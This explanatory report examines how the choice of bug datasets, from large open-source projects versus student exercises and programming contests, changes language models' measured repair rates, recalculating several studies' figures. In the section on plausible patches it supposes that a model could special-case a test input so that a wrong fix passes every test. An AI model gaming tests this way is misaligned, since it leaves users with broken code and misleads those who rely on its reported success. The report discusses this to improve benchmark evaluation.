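# How the choice of bug datasets changes the measured ability of language models: large-project bugs versus student and competition bugs

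## What is a bug benchmark made of, and how can its make-up mislead?

A bug benchmark is a collection of known faults in programs, each with a way to check whether a proposed repair works. Researchers and AI companies use these benchmarks to rate large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, at *automated program repair*, which means producing a code change that fixes a bug without human help. The rating is usually the percentage of bugs fixed, so it depends on which bugs are in the collection. These range from mistakes in twenty-line exercises for a first programming course to faults in web frameworks and compilers that teams have maintained for years.

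Bug benchmarks predate the use of language models for program repair. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015), built two of them because research groups kept picking their own test bugs and few papers compared repair methods directly. Researchers later relied too heavily on one shared benchmark. Durieux and Martinez (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, looked at 24 repair tools for Java and found that 22 had been tested on the Defects4J bug collection, often on no other. Evaluators now have many more collections to choose from, and *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) surveys software defect datasets.

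*Benchmark composition* means what a test set consists of: the source of its items, their languages, sizes and dates, and how they were selected. *Bug provenance* is narrower and means where a bug came from and who or what reported it.

### One bug, from failure to verdict

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, show a bug caused by one missing character. It is in a Java program that a contestant submitted to AtCoder, a site that runs programming contests. The program should determine whether adding two whole numbers by hand involves a carry. It works through the digits from the right, checking whether the numbers' last digits add up to more than ten (`a % 10 + b % 10 > 10`). It should check whether they add up to ten or more (`>= 10`).

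A benchmark item consists of a faulty program, a repaired version and a set of tests, each pairing an input with the right answer. For example, a faulty addition program might carry only when the units digits sum to more than ten. It gets 12 + 34 right because no carry is needed, and 27 + 18 right because 7 and 8 make 15. It gets 15 + 25 wrong because 5 and 5 make exactly ten. At least one test must fail on the faulty program, since otherwise the tests could not distinguish it from the repaired version. *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) defines a bug-fix as a pair of successive program versions plus a test suite, where the earlier version fails at least one test and the later version fails none.

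Sun and colleagues then give the model an example of another repair, the faulty function, and a line introducing the fixed function, which the model writes. They collect up to 30 candidate repairs for each contest bug, remove duplicates, and rerun the tests on each remaining candidate. A candidate that passes every test is a *plausible patch*.

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose 15 + 25 is the only test in which two digits make exactly ten. A model could add a special case for two fives, pass all the tests, and leave the program wrong about 14 + 26. So people read the plausible patches. In this study, the first two authors compared each one with the known repair and counted it as a *correct patch* if it behaved the same way. The code could be different, since `> 9` is equivalent to `>= 10` for whole numbers. The terms vary between papers. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program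 Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) write "valid" where Sun and colleagues write "correct", and Durieux and Martinez distinguish "patched" bugs from "fixed" ones.

Items from large projects often have a slightly different format. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. According to the bug report, the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. An *agent*, a model that works in steps with tools for searching, editing and running code, receives the report and the entire code base as it was before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent has finished, the evaluators run two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. In this example, it includes a check that the call returns the right formula. The second group passed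 both before and after the developers' fix and must still pass, to catch repairs that break something else.

If both groups of tests pass, the item counts as resolved, usually without anyone reading the patch. "Resolved" is therefore closer in meaning to "plausible" than to "correct". Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in their survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, explain that reviewing patches by hand is impractical because each evaluation has hundreds of items.

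### What the scores count

The *repair rate* is the share of bugs in a dataset for which a model produced at least one correct patch:

repair rate = bugs with at least one correct patch ÷ all bugs in the dataset

If a model finds plausible patches for 30 bugs out of 100, and reviewers accept a patch for 20 of those, the repair rate is 20%. Sun and colleagues also report precision, which divides by the 30 bugs with plausible patches instead of all 100, giving 67%.

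The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks on which an agent's final change passes the tests. An agent that resolves 150 of 500 tasks has a resolve rate of 30%.

The repair rate and the resolve rate are not directly comparable. The repair rate applies a stricter standard for success but usually allows many more attempts. Sun and colleagues generated up to 200 patches for each bug from a large project. Rondon and colleagues ran their agent 20 times on every bug and counted a bug as repaired if at least one patch was good. The resolve rate in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is based on a single attempt.

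Scores also depend on how much help the model gets. *Fault localisation* is the work of finding the place in the code that needs to change. For the contest bug, that means picking out the one line with the comparison, while the agent in the SymPy case has to search a whole library. Sun and colleagues instead give the model the faulty function, so that a failure to find the bug is not counted as a failure to repair it. This suits a *single-function bug*, one whose fix lies inside one function, such as the carry bug. A bug is not single-function if its fix also changes code that calls the function from another file.

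A benchmark can also mislead because of *contamination*, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Some papers call this data leakage. The SymPy repair has been on the public web for years, so it may well be in the training data of a model trained on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never had them. The common precaution is to use bugs whose fixes appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no material entered its training data. Evaluators can also test for contamination directly, for instance by asking a model to recite a fix from the task's name.

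### The main datasets

Ten datasets matter most for comparing bugs from large projects with bugs from students and competitions. The years are those of first release.

| Dataset | Where the bugs come from | Language | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 17 open-source projects | Java | 2014 | 854 |
| BugsCpp | Open-source projects | C and C++ | 2023 | 215 |
| IntroClass | Student answers to six course assignments | C | 2015 | 998 |
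| IntroClass-Java | IntroClass programs translated into Java | Java | 2016 | 297 |
| ConDefects | Failed contest submissions on AtCoder | Java, Python | 2023 | 2,879 |
| QuixBugs | Small exercise programs | Java, Python | 2017 | 40 programs |
| GitBug-Java | 55 open-source repositories | Java | 2024 | 199 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Issues from 12 open-source repositories | Python | 2024 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23 open-source and 18 startup repositories | Several | 2025 | 1,865 |
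| GITS-Eval | Google's internal issue tracker | Several | 2025 | 178 |

Two papers can both report a score on Defects4J but have tested different bugs, because the benchmark changes between releases and evaluators select bugs that suit their methods. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) began with 357 bugs from five programs. The current release lists 854, plus ten that the maintainers retired, partly because newer versions of Java no longer reproduce them. Sun and colleagues kept only single-function bugs, which left 483 of the 835 bugs then in Defects4J and 106 of the 215 in BugsCpp.

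Researchers also use "enterprise" to describe different kinds of code. Sun and colleagues call the bugs in Defects4J and BugsCpp "enterprise-grade", yet Defects4J consists of open-source libraries and tools such as Gson, jsoup and JFreeChart. Deng and colleagues call the problems in SWE-bench Pro "enterprise-level", although more than half of its repositories are open source and the rest belonged to early-stage startups. Rondon and colleagues use "enterprise context" to refer to private code at a very large company. Three plainer terms avoid this confusion. *Large-project bugs* come from software maintained by teams, whoever owns it; *company-code bugs* come from private code that a business owns; and *algorithmic-assignment bugs* come from short programs written for a course exercise or a contest.

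### How the datasets differ

Bug benchmarks differ most visibly in where their bugs come from, but even within one kind of source, a few projects can dominate. GitBug-Java draws on 55 repositories, but 81 of its 199 bugs come from a single application, traccar, and 29 from jsoup. A model trained heavily on those two code bases has an advantage on more than half the bugs. Deng and colleagues capped tasks at 100 per repository for this reason.

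Benchmarks that take bugs from different sources often differ in programming language too. SWE-bench Verified is all Python and BugsCpp is all C and C++, so a difference in a model's scores on them could come from either the projects or the language. IntroClass-Java offers an unusual way to separate these effects, because it translates C programs from IntroClass into Java while keeping their structure.

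Bug benchmarks differ greatly in program length. According to Durieux and Martinez, the program behind a Defects4J bug averages 129,592 lines of Java, compared with 230 for IntroClass-Java and 190 for QuixBugs. ConDefects programs are also short, at about 181 lines per Java file and 41 per Python file. How much this difference matters depends on the set-up. An agent has to find its way through the whole program, but for a model that receives only one function, the length of that function matters instead.

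Who or what reported a bug matters because reports differ in how much information they contain. Of the 178 bugs in GITS-Eval, people reported 78 and automated tools reported 100. Half of the automated reports came from sanitizers, which watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults, and half came from an analyser that looks for tests whose outcome depends on the order in which they run. Automated reports typically include commands that reproduce the failure, but a person's report may not. In a programming contest, the only report is a "wrong answer" verdict from the site's judging system.

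A bug's date affects the risk of contamination. When Silva and colleagues wrote in 2023, most Defects4J bugs were between 10 and 15 years old, so they restricted their own collection to fixes from that year. *ConDefects* (Wu and Zhang, 2023) used submissions from October 2021 onwards because ChatGPT's training data then ended in September 2021. These precautions work only for a time, since both collections are public and a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have had either of them in its training data. Google's set has more lasting protection because the code is private, though that wouldn't help with a model that Google trains on its own code.

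Selection filters deserve more attention than they get. Silva and colleagues started with 66,042 Java repositories and could run 1,363 of them. From 51,276 commits (recorded changes) in those repositories, they got 348 candidate fixes, of which 199 passed checks that the tests gave the same result every time and that the change repaired a bug. The remaining fixes come from projects with automated tests that run without trouble on other people's machines, so few come from untidy projects.

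Filters also affect repair size, with some favoring small repairs and others large ones. ConDefects accepts only programs with a single faulty statement. GITS-Eval excludes fixes of 150 lines or more and reports that rely on screenshots. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits from SWE-bench Pro, so its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. They point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. Defects4J's maintainers trim each developer's fix by hand, leaving only the part that repairs the bug.

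Some filtering is clearly good. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software developers check each candidate task and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. But as Jiang and colleagues observe, the discarded tasks include the harder and more ambiguous ones that made the original set realistic.

Finally, the benchmarks grade patches differently. Sun et al. and Rondon et al. have people judge the patches that pass the tests, while both SWE-bench sets rely on tests alone. SWE-bench Pro also includes new features and code improvements, so its resolve rate only partly measures bug fixing.

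### How the mix can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how a benchmark's mix of bugs can affect a comparison of models. Each of three models has a fixed success rate on contest bugs and a fixed success rate on large-project bugs. One benchmark contains 80 contest bugs and 20 project bugs, and the other contains 20 contest bugs and 80 project bugs.

| Model | Contest bugs fixed | Project bugs fixed | Score with 80 contest, 20 project | Score with 20 contest, 80 project |
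|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 36% | 24% |
| C | 70% | 25% | 61% | 34% |

Model A beats model B by 14 points on the first benchmark and loses to it by 4 on the second. Neither model changed. The arithmetic is a weighted average: if *w* is the fraction of contest bugs in the set, then

score = *w* × (contest success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (project success rate)

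For A this gives 10 + 50*w* per cent and for B 20 + 20*w* per cent. The two are equal when *w* is one third, and A leads when the share of contest bugs is larger than that, B when it is smaller. Whoever assembles the benchmark picks *w*, often without meaning to, by taking whatever bugs were easiest to collect.

A more serious error is possible with Model C, which is better than A at both kinds of bug and so scores higher on any benchmark they share. Suppose C's developers publish a score on the second benchmark and A's developers publish one on the first. People who compare C's 34% with A's 50% would wrongly conclude that A is the stronger model, even though both scores are accurate. Separate success rates for each kind of bug would expose the error.

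Real comparisons are harder to interpret because the kind of bug is seldom the only thing that varies. If a model does better on the Python half of ConDefects than on BugsCpp, the reason might be the contest origin of the ConDefects programs, but it might also be their language, their length, or the restriction to one faulty statement. These other differences are *confounds*, factors that vary along with the one under study and whose effects are easily mistaken for its effect. Jiang and colleagues meet the same difficulty with the *scaffold*, the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget of steps. The scaffolds with the highest reported resolve rates let the model choose its own next step, but they also run on the newest and strongest models, so the survey does not attribute the high rates to scaffold design alone.

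## Do language models fix assignment bugs more often than bugs from large projects?

Sun and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that language models fix assignment bugs far more often than bugs from large projects. The counts they published alongside their percentages support this conclusion for one of the four models in the study. For two others, the answer depends on which datasets one compares and how one averages them. The fourth did better on large-project bugs.

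### The study and its headline

The four models are Meta's CodeLlama-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, the BigCode project's StarCoder (15.5B), and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. LLaMA-2 is a general-purpose model, while the other three specialise in code. DeepSeek-Coder dates from 2024 and the rest from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but few later studies have tested models on so many datasets of both kinds of bug using one procedure.

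The test set held 2,309 single-function bugs, 589 from large projects and 1,720 from algorithmic assignments. For the contest bugs, the researchers took ConDefects problems with faulty submissions in both Java and Python, then picked one submission per language at random. The models produced more than 600,000 patches. The table shows how many bugs each model patched correctly. The row for Defects4J v2.0 covers only the bugs added in that release.

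| Dataset | Bugs | CodeLlama | LLaMA | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J v1.2 (Java) | 255 | 40 (15.7%) | 19 (7.5%) | 42 (16.5%) | 44 (17.3%) |
| Defects4J v2.0 (Java) | 228 | 34 (14.9%) | 18 (7.9%) | 44 (19.3%) | 50 (21.9%) |
| BugsCpp (C and C++) | 106 | 5 (4.7%) | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.8%) | 6 (5.7%) |
| IntroClass-C | 297 | 59 (19.9%) | 16 (5.4%) | 72 (24.2%) | 135 (45.5%) |
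| IntroClass-Java | 297 | 51 (17.2%) | 5 (1.7%) | 68 (22.9%) | 125 (42.1%) |
| ConDefects-Java | 563 | 50 (8.9%) | 7 (1.2%) | 75 (13.3%) | 127 (22.6%) |
| ConDefects-Python | 563 | 46 (8.2%) | 9 (1.6%) | 79 (14.0%) | 121 (21.5%) |

To illustrate the difference, Sun and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Coder's fix rates of 45.5% on IntroClass-C and 5.7% on BugsCpp. That eightfold gap is between the model's best and worst datasets. The model also fixed 21.9% of the newer Defects4J bugs and 21.5% of the Python contest bugs, a pair of results that would suggest origin makes no difference. The one exception they mention to their conclusion is LLaMA, which did worse on assignments than on large projects.

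The models also fixed different bugs. Among the newer Defects4J bugs, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 19 that no other model fixed, StarCoder 10, CodeLlama 4 and LLaMA 1. Leaving a couple of dozen of these bugs out of a benchmark could therefore change the ranking of the top models considerably.

### Averaging the datasets or pooling the bugs

The seven rows can be combined into one comparison by averaging the dataset rates, which gives each dataset equal weight, or by pooling all the bugs, which gives each bug equal weight. The figures below are recalculated from the study's counts.

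| Model | Average of dataset rates: large-project | Average of dataset rates: assignment | Pooled: large-project | Pooled: assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 11.8% | 13.5% | 13.4% (79 of 589) | 12.0% (206 of 1,720) |
| LLaMA | 5.4% | 2.5% | 6.5% (38 of 589) | 2.2% (37 of 1,720) |
| StarCoder | 12.9% | 18.6% | 15.1% (89 of 589) | 17.1% (294 of 1,720) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 14.9% | 32.9% | 17.0% (100 of 589) | 29.5% (508 of 1,720) |

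CodeLlama looks better at assignment bugs if one averages the datasets, but better at large-project bugs if one pools the bugs. IntroClass causes much of this difference. It makes up two of the four assignment datasets, and so half of the average, but only about a third of the assignment bugs. CodeLlama fixed 18.5% of the IntroClass bugs and 8.5% of the ConDefects bugs, so its assignment score rises when IntroClass has more weight. CodeLlama did badly on BugsCpp, which lowers its large-project score more when one averages, because BugsCpp accounts for a third of the large-project average but only 18% of the pooled bugs.

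Pooling and averaging both have weaknesses. Pooling gives the largest datasets the most weight, and their sizes partly reflect how many bugs the researchers chose to keep. Averaging depends on what counts as a dataset. If the two parts of Defects4J count as one, CodeLlama's large-project average drops from 11.8% to 10.0%, even though the model fixed the same bugs. IntroClass arguably deserves less weight than either method gives it, because all its programs are solutions to the same six exercises.

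With samples of this size, a gap of about three percentage points between the pooled rates could easily be due to chance. CodeLlama's pooled rates differ by 1.4 points and StarCoder's by 2.0, so by this measure each model does about equally well on assignment and large-project bugs. DeepSeek-Coder's rate is more than 12 points higher on assignments, LLaMA's is more than 4 points higher on large projects, and chance is a poor explanation for either gap.

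### Java against Java

The pooled figures still mix languages, since all the C++ bugs are in the large-project group and all the Python bugs are in the assignment group. Only Java has a substantial dataset of each kind, so restricting the comparison to Java removes language as a confound. The Java-only rates are also recalculations.

| Model | Defects4J (483 bugs) | ConDefects-Java (563 bugs) | IntroClass-Java (297 bugs) |
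|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 15.3% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA | 7.7% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| StarCoder | 17.8% | 13.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 19.5% | 22.6% | 42.1% |

Three of the four models fixed a larger share of the large-project bugs in Defects4J than of the contest bugs in ConDefects-Java, the opposite of the headline result. CodeLlama's fix rate was nearly twice as high on the large-project bugs, and LLaMA's was six times as high. StarCoder's difference was smaller and only just beyond what chance would produce. DeepSeek-Coder did better on the contest bugs by 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

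When IntroClass-Java replaces ConDefects-Java, every model except LLaMA fixes assignment bugs more often than large-project bugs. Assignment bugs therefore vary too much to be treated as equally difficult. DeepSeek-Coder fixed student programs almost twice as often as contest programs in the same language. When the two Java assignment sets are pooled, CodeLlama, LLaMA and StarCoder still fix large-project bugs more often, though StarCoder's margin shrinks to about one point.

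The weaker models may have struggled with contest bugs because the prompt did not include the contest problem. A function from a library such as JFreeChart usually has a descriptive name and works on named objects, but a contest program may consist of a function called `solve` that reads some numbers and prints another. The model then has to infer the program's purpose before it can find the bug. This is a guess, since nobody tested the models on the same bugs with the problem text added. The models may also have done better on Defects4J because they saw its fixes in training, as those had been public for years by then.

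The measured gap between models also depends on the kind of bug. On Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 94 bugs and CodeLlama fixed 74, a ratio of about 1.3. On ConDefects-Java, they fixed 127 and 50, a ratio of 2.5, and the ratio on IntroClass-Java is almost the same. DeepSeek-Coder has nearly five times as many parameters as CodeLlama. The paper argues from the Defects4J results that doubling a model's size brings much less than double the repairs, but the advantage of the larger model looks much greater from the contest results alone.

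### Unequal attempts and unequal examples

Sun and colleagues allowed 200 attempts and put two sample repairs in the prompt for large-project bugs, compared with 30 attempts and one sample repair for assignment bugs.

Extra attempts raise the repair rate because a bug counts as fixed if any one patch is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, it has a 26% chance of fixing it at least once in 30 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. For a bug that the model fixes half the time, going from 30 to 200 attempts makes practically no difference. So a larger budget mostly helps with bugs that the model rarely fixes on a single attempt.

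The researchers cut the number of attempts to save computing time, after seeing that most correct patches for large-project bugs came early. CodeLlama, LLaMA and StarCoder each had just one correct patch outside their first 30 attempts. But DeepSeek-Coder found only 76.59% of its correct patches within the first 30, which is consistent with 72 of its 94 Defects4J fixes. These figures can be used to estimate the results of allowing 30 attempts for both kinds of bugs, assuming that the other three models would each lose one Defects4J fix.

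| Model | Defects4J, 200 attempts | Defects4J, first 30 attempts | ConDefects-Java, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 74 (15.3%) | 73 (15.1%) | 50 (8.9%) |
| LLaMA | 37 (7.7%) | 36 (7.5%) | 7 (1.2%) |
| StarCoder | 86 (17.8%) | 85 (17.6%) | 75 (13.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 94 (19.5%) | 72 (14.9%) | 127 (22.6%) |

DeepSeek-Coder's advantage on contest bugs grows from 3.1 points to 7.7, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The order of the models also changes. At 30 attempts, StarCoder comes first on Defects4J, and DeepSeek-Coder is level with CodeLlama, a model about a fifth of its size. On the contest bugs, DeepSeek-Coder is still far ahead of both. One model leads on every dataset only with the larger budget.

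One could also equalise the number of attempts by raising it to 200 for the assignment bugs. The researchers ran StarCoder for longer on IntroClass-Java, and 95.77% of its correct patches came within the first 30 attempts. That percentage is consistent with 68 of 71 patches, so StarCoder would have gained three fixes. They did no such run on the assignment sets with DeepSeek-Coder, the model that gained most from extra attempts on Defects4J.

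The difference in examples is harder to correct for. Both prompts included an example repair of a short greatest-common-divisor program, written in the same language as the bug. The large-project prompt also included the shortest other bug from the same project and its fix. This second example can show a model the project's naming conventions, helper functions and error handling. Contest programs don't belong to a larger project, so their prompt had no second example.

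The study did not measure how much the same-project example helped, but when the greatest-common-divisor example was removed from the contest prompts, the models fixed fewer bugs. On ConDefects-Java, CodeLlama went from 50 fixes to 28, StarCoder from 75 to 53, LLaMA from 7 to 1 and DeepSeek-Coder from 127 to 118. Examples evidently help the weaker models most, and those models did better on large projects.

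So the unequal prompts could have produced some of the Java reversal. At equal attempts, StarCoder would need about 24 more contest fixes to match its rate on Defects4J. Adding one example to its prompt produced 22 more, so a second might well close the gap. CodeLlama and LLaMA would each need about 35 more fixes, but one example added only 22 for CodeLlama and 6 for LLaMA, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the whole reversal for those two models. For DeepSeek-Coder, the unequal prompts and the unequal attempts both work against the headline result, so equalizing them should widen its gap.

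Another experiment in the paper shows how much the prompt can affect the results. DeepSeek-Coder wrote an analysis of each contest bug, and all four models received that analysis instead of an example. The number of ConDefects-Java bugs that LLaMA fixed rose to 32, from 1 with neither an analysis nor an example. The number that DeepSeek-Coder fixed fell to 63, or 11.2%, far below its rate on Defects4J. Some of the analyses were wrong and misled the models. For the carry bug, the analysis gave the cause as a missing check for numbers divisible by ten, and DeepSeek-Coder fixed that instead of the comparison.

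### Comparisons with other models

Several later papers tested models on both kinds of bug, though the comparison was usually not their main purpose. In all of them, models fixed a larger share of the bugs in small programs, and most reported a larger gap than Sun and colleagues did.

*PSearch* (2025) proposes a repair method and, as a baseline, tests 13 language models without it. Each model had 16 attempts per bug on both Defects4J and the Java half of QuixBugs. All 13 did better on QuixBugs, where almost every fix changes a single line in a well-known algorithm. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fixed 35 of the 40 QuixBugs programs and 128 of the 835 Defects4J bugs. It fixed none of the many Defects4J bugs that need changes in several functions, but even on the 483 single-function bugs its rate was only 26.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, closer in size to Sun et al.'s smaller models, fixed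 25 of the QuixBugs programs and 86 Defects4J bugs. The reversal on ConDefects-Java therefore doesn't extend to every set of small Java programs.

In *Defects4C*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare their own benchmark of single-function faults from open-source projects with CodeFlaws, a set of 3,902 failed contest submissions. Both sets are in C or C++, so the language family stays the same. With one attempt per bug, GPT-4 fixed 93% of the contest bugs and 9% of the project bugs. CodeLlama-34B, a larger version of the model in Sun et al.'s study, fixed 91% and 4%. But it fixed only 16.4% of the bugs in DebugBench, which contains practice problems with bugs that GPT-4 inserted, even though DebugBench and CodeFlaws would both count as collections of small-program bugs.

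*ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026) comes closest to a repetition on newer models. It compares four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3, on contest bugs from CodeFlaws and large-project bugs from Defects4J. With a plain prompt and no examples, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 56.8% of the contest bugs and 10.7% of the large-project bugs, while Qwen-3 fixed 55.1% and 9.9%. With the paper's scaffold, also called ASAD, which splits difficult bugs among several agents, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 81.4% and 32.5%, so the gap changed little, from 46.1 to 48.9 percentage points.

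This comparison is also confounded, because CodeFlaws is in C and Defects4J in Java, and a correct fix is defined more strictly for Defects4J. The stricter standard can explain little of the gap, since ASAD's patches passed the tests for only 277 of the 854 Defects4J bugs (32%). A more serious problem is that the two CodeFlaws results are hard to reconcile. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, scored 94% in Wang and colleagues' test, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% in Majdoub and colleagues' plain-prompt test. The two teams must have set the task differently, so the size of either gap is less reliable than its direction.

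*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reduces a different confound, contamination, by testing GPT-3.5 on two Java alternatives to Defects4J that appeared after the model's training cutoff. One is HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercise programs with deliberately inserted bugs, and the other is a collection of 73 recent bugs from open-source projects. The paper's tool, also called DebugRepair, has the model insert print statements into a faulty function and read the output before it tries again. With this tool, the model fixed 94% of the exercise bugs and 48% of the project bugs.

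| Study | Model | Small-program bugs fixed | Large-project bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PSearch* | GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% (QuixBugs) | 15.3% (Defects4J) |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 93.0% (CodeFlaws) | 9.0% (Defects4C) |
| Majdoub and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8% (CodeFlaws) | 10.7% (Defects4J) |
| Majdoub and colleagues | Qwen-3 | 55.1% (CodeFlaws) | 9.9% (Defects4J) |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with DebugRepair | 93.9% (HumanEval-Java) | 47.9% (recent project bugs) |

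For stronger models, the evidence on large-project bugs and the evidence on contest bugs come from separate papers. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on the same 483 single-function Defects4J bugs as Sun et al. It fixed 269 (56%) without the tool and 359 (74%) with it, while DeepSeek-Coder had fixed 94. GPT-5.5 needed fewer attempts, at most 32 per bug, but it also had more help because its prompt specified the faulty lines and not just the faulty function.

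The small-program sets have become too easy. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* that many methods are now nearly perfect on QuixBugs and IntroClass. Even with GPT-3.5, DebugRepair fixed all 40 QuixBugs programs, compared with 46% of the Defects4J bugs, a gap of 54 points. Once a model fixes every bug in one set, the gap depends only on its score on the other. With GPT-5.5 the gap can be no more than 26 points, but a smaller gap would not mean that the two kinds of bug are closer in difficulty for the newer model.

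Liu and colleagues collected harder contest bugs from 640 C++ programs submitted to AtCoder's intermediate and advanced contests. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, fixed 295 of the programs, or 46%, when told which lines were faulty. The researchers then removed the simplest bugs and those that most of their earlier set-ups could fix, which left 211. GPT-5 fixed 175 of these. Contest bugs can evidently still distinguish good models from better ones if the bugs are difficult enough.

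In *BRIEF*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on all 835 large-project bugs in Defects4J. They used two repair tools, each with and without BRIEF, an added step that writes and checks a repair plan. For bugs whose fix is one continuous block of code, the model's repair rate ranged from 13% to 59% depending on the set-up. On the AtCoder bugs it ranged from 17.5% to 46%, depending on the tool and on how precisely the prompt marked the fault. These ranges overlap almost entirely, but the two papers differ in language, tools and prompts, so the overlap doesn't prove that the gap has closed. Still, the choice of tool changed this model's repair rate by at least as much as any difference we could attribute to the kind of bug.

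### Length, repair size and rewriting

If models do fix small-program bugs more often, the reason may be that the programs are shorter, rather than that students and contestants wrote them. Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with two similar bugs. The one from Defects4J, Lang-51, is in a function of 51 lines. The one from BugsCpp is in a function of 166 lines, and all four models failed to fix it. Of DeepSeek-Coder's patches for the longer function, 76% changed the wrong place and 20% did not compile. Across the datasets, the functions the models repaired were typically shorter than the ones they failed on, and success fell sharply above 100 lines.

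That makes length a serious alternative to origin as an explanation. The study does not separate the two because it does not compare large-project and assignment functions of equal length. It has only one matched pair, whose members differ in both language and length.

In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) come closer to an experiment by making small Python programs from four existing benchmarks more complicated without changing what they do. Their tool, GeneBench, moves steps into new functions and files, adds threads and calls to outside libraries, and renames variables. Performance fell by 35.2% on average across 13 models and four tasks, including bug repair. On bug repair, the models did about as badly as on SWE-bench, whose bugs come from real projects. The programs still came from the same benchmarks, so complexity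 alone can produce a large drop. However, some of the added code serves no purpose. One rewritten program runs a statistical test on a few fixed numbers and ignores the result, which is not how code in large projects usually becomes complicated.

The complexity of the lines that need repair explains only a small part of the gap between CodeFlaws and Defects4J. Majdoub and colleagues sorted bugs into complexity levels by the number of lines in the known fix and a formula that estimates how hard those lines are to understand. Among the low-complexity bugs, DeepSeek-V3 with ASAD fixed 85.5% on CodeFlaws and 38.1% on Defects4J. Nearly half of the Defects4J bugs are in the highest level, which has no CodeFlaws bugs. But if Defects4J had the same mix of levels as CodeFlaws, its overall score would rise only from 32% to 36%, according to a recalculation from the published rates, compared with 83%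 for CodeFlaws. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps the surrounding code, the programming language or the way the researchers set the task.

*An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) found that even bugs of the same type can have very different repair rates in different collections. It covers a different field, programs that engineers convert into circuit designs.

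Language models fix bugs less often when the repair needs several separate changes, both in large projects and in contests. In Su and colleagues' best set-up, GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, fixed 62% of the Defects4J bugs that need one continuous change and 10% of those that need changes in several places. The gap was smaller for contest bugs. In Liu and colleagues' study, at least one set-up repaired 78.5% of the bugs with a single faulty line, but only half of those that needed several changes, at least one of them longer than a line. Sun et al. kept only single-function bugs, which excluded many large-project bugs that need scattered changes. Including them would probably make the comparison favour assignments more.

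A model can fix a contest program without finding the bug, by solving the problem again. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gathered about 3,000 submissions from the contest site Codeforces and tested three models of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The models solved more problems when they wrote a program from scratch than when they patched the faulty one, even if the faulty one was close to correct. When asked for a patch, they changed more lines than the human contestants had, and sometimes they replaced the whole program. Such a replacement counts as a fix if it passes the tests, just as a one-character change does. Rewriting a large program such as a compiler to fix one bug is impractical, so a high score on contest bugs may partly reflect a skill that is of little use in a large project.

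## How does the way student and competition bugs are collected affect scores?

DeepSeek-Coder fixed 42% of the student bugs in IntroClass-Java but only 23% of the Java contest bugs in ConDefects. Both sets of bugs come from short Java programs, but the datasets' creators kept different kinds of failed programs. Those choices affect how hard a dataset is, and some also make its scores less certain than you would expect from the number of bugs.

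### Student exercises

Le Goues and colleagues took the IntroClass programs from an introductory C course with about 200 students at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments include finding the median of three numbers and turning a score into a letter grade. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission they learned how many tests their program had passed, but not what the tests were, and part of their grade depended on that number. They could also use a reference program to get the correct output for any input.

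The researchers saved every submission and ran it against two test suites. They kept the 998 versions that passed at least one test in a suite and failed at least one other. They thought a program that fails every test is usually too malformed to count as buggy. Excluding such programs probably raises scores.

The IntroClass rule also removes many typical beginners' mistakes. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from an earlier analysis of 37 million compilations of students' Java programs, which counted 18 kinds of mistake. Mismatched parentheses were the most common, at 33%. A program with mismatched parentheses doesn't compile, so it can't pass any test, and the IntroClass rule would exclude it. Almost all the failures in IntroClass (8,469 of 8,884 failed test runs) are wrong outputs, and few are crashes or endless loops.

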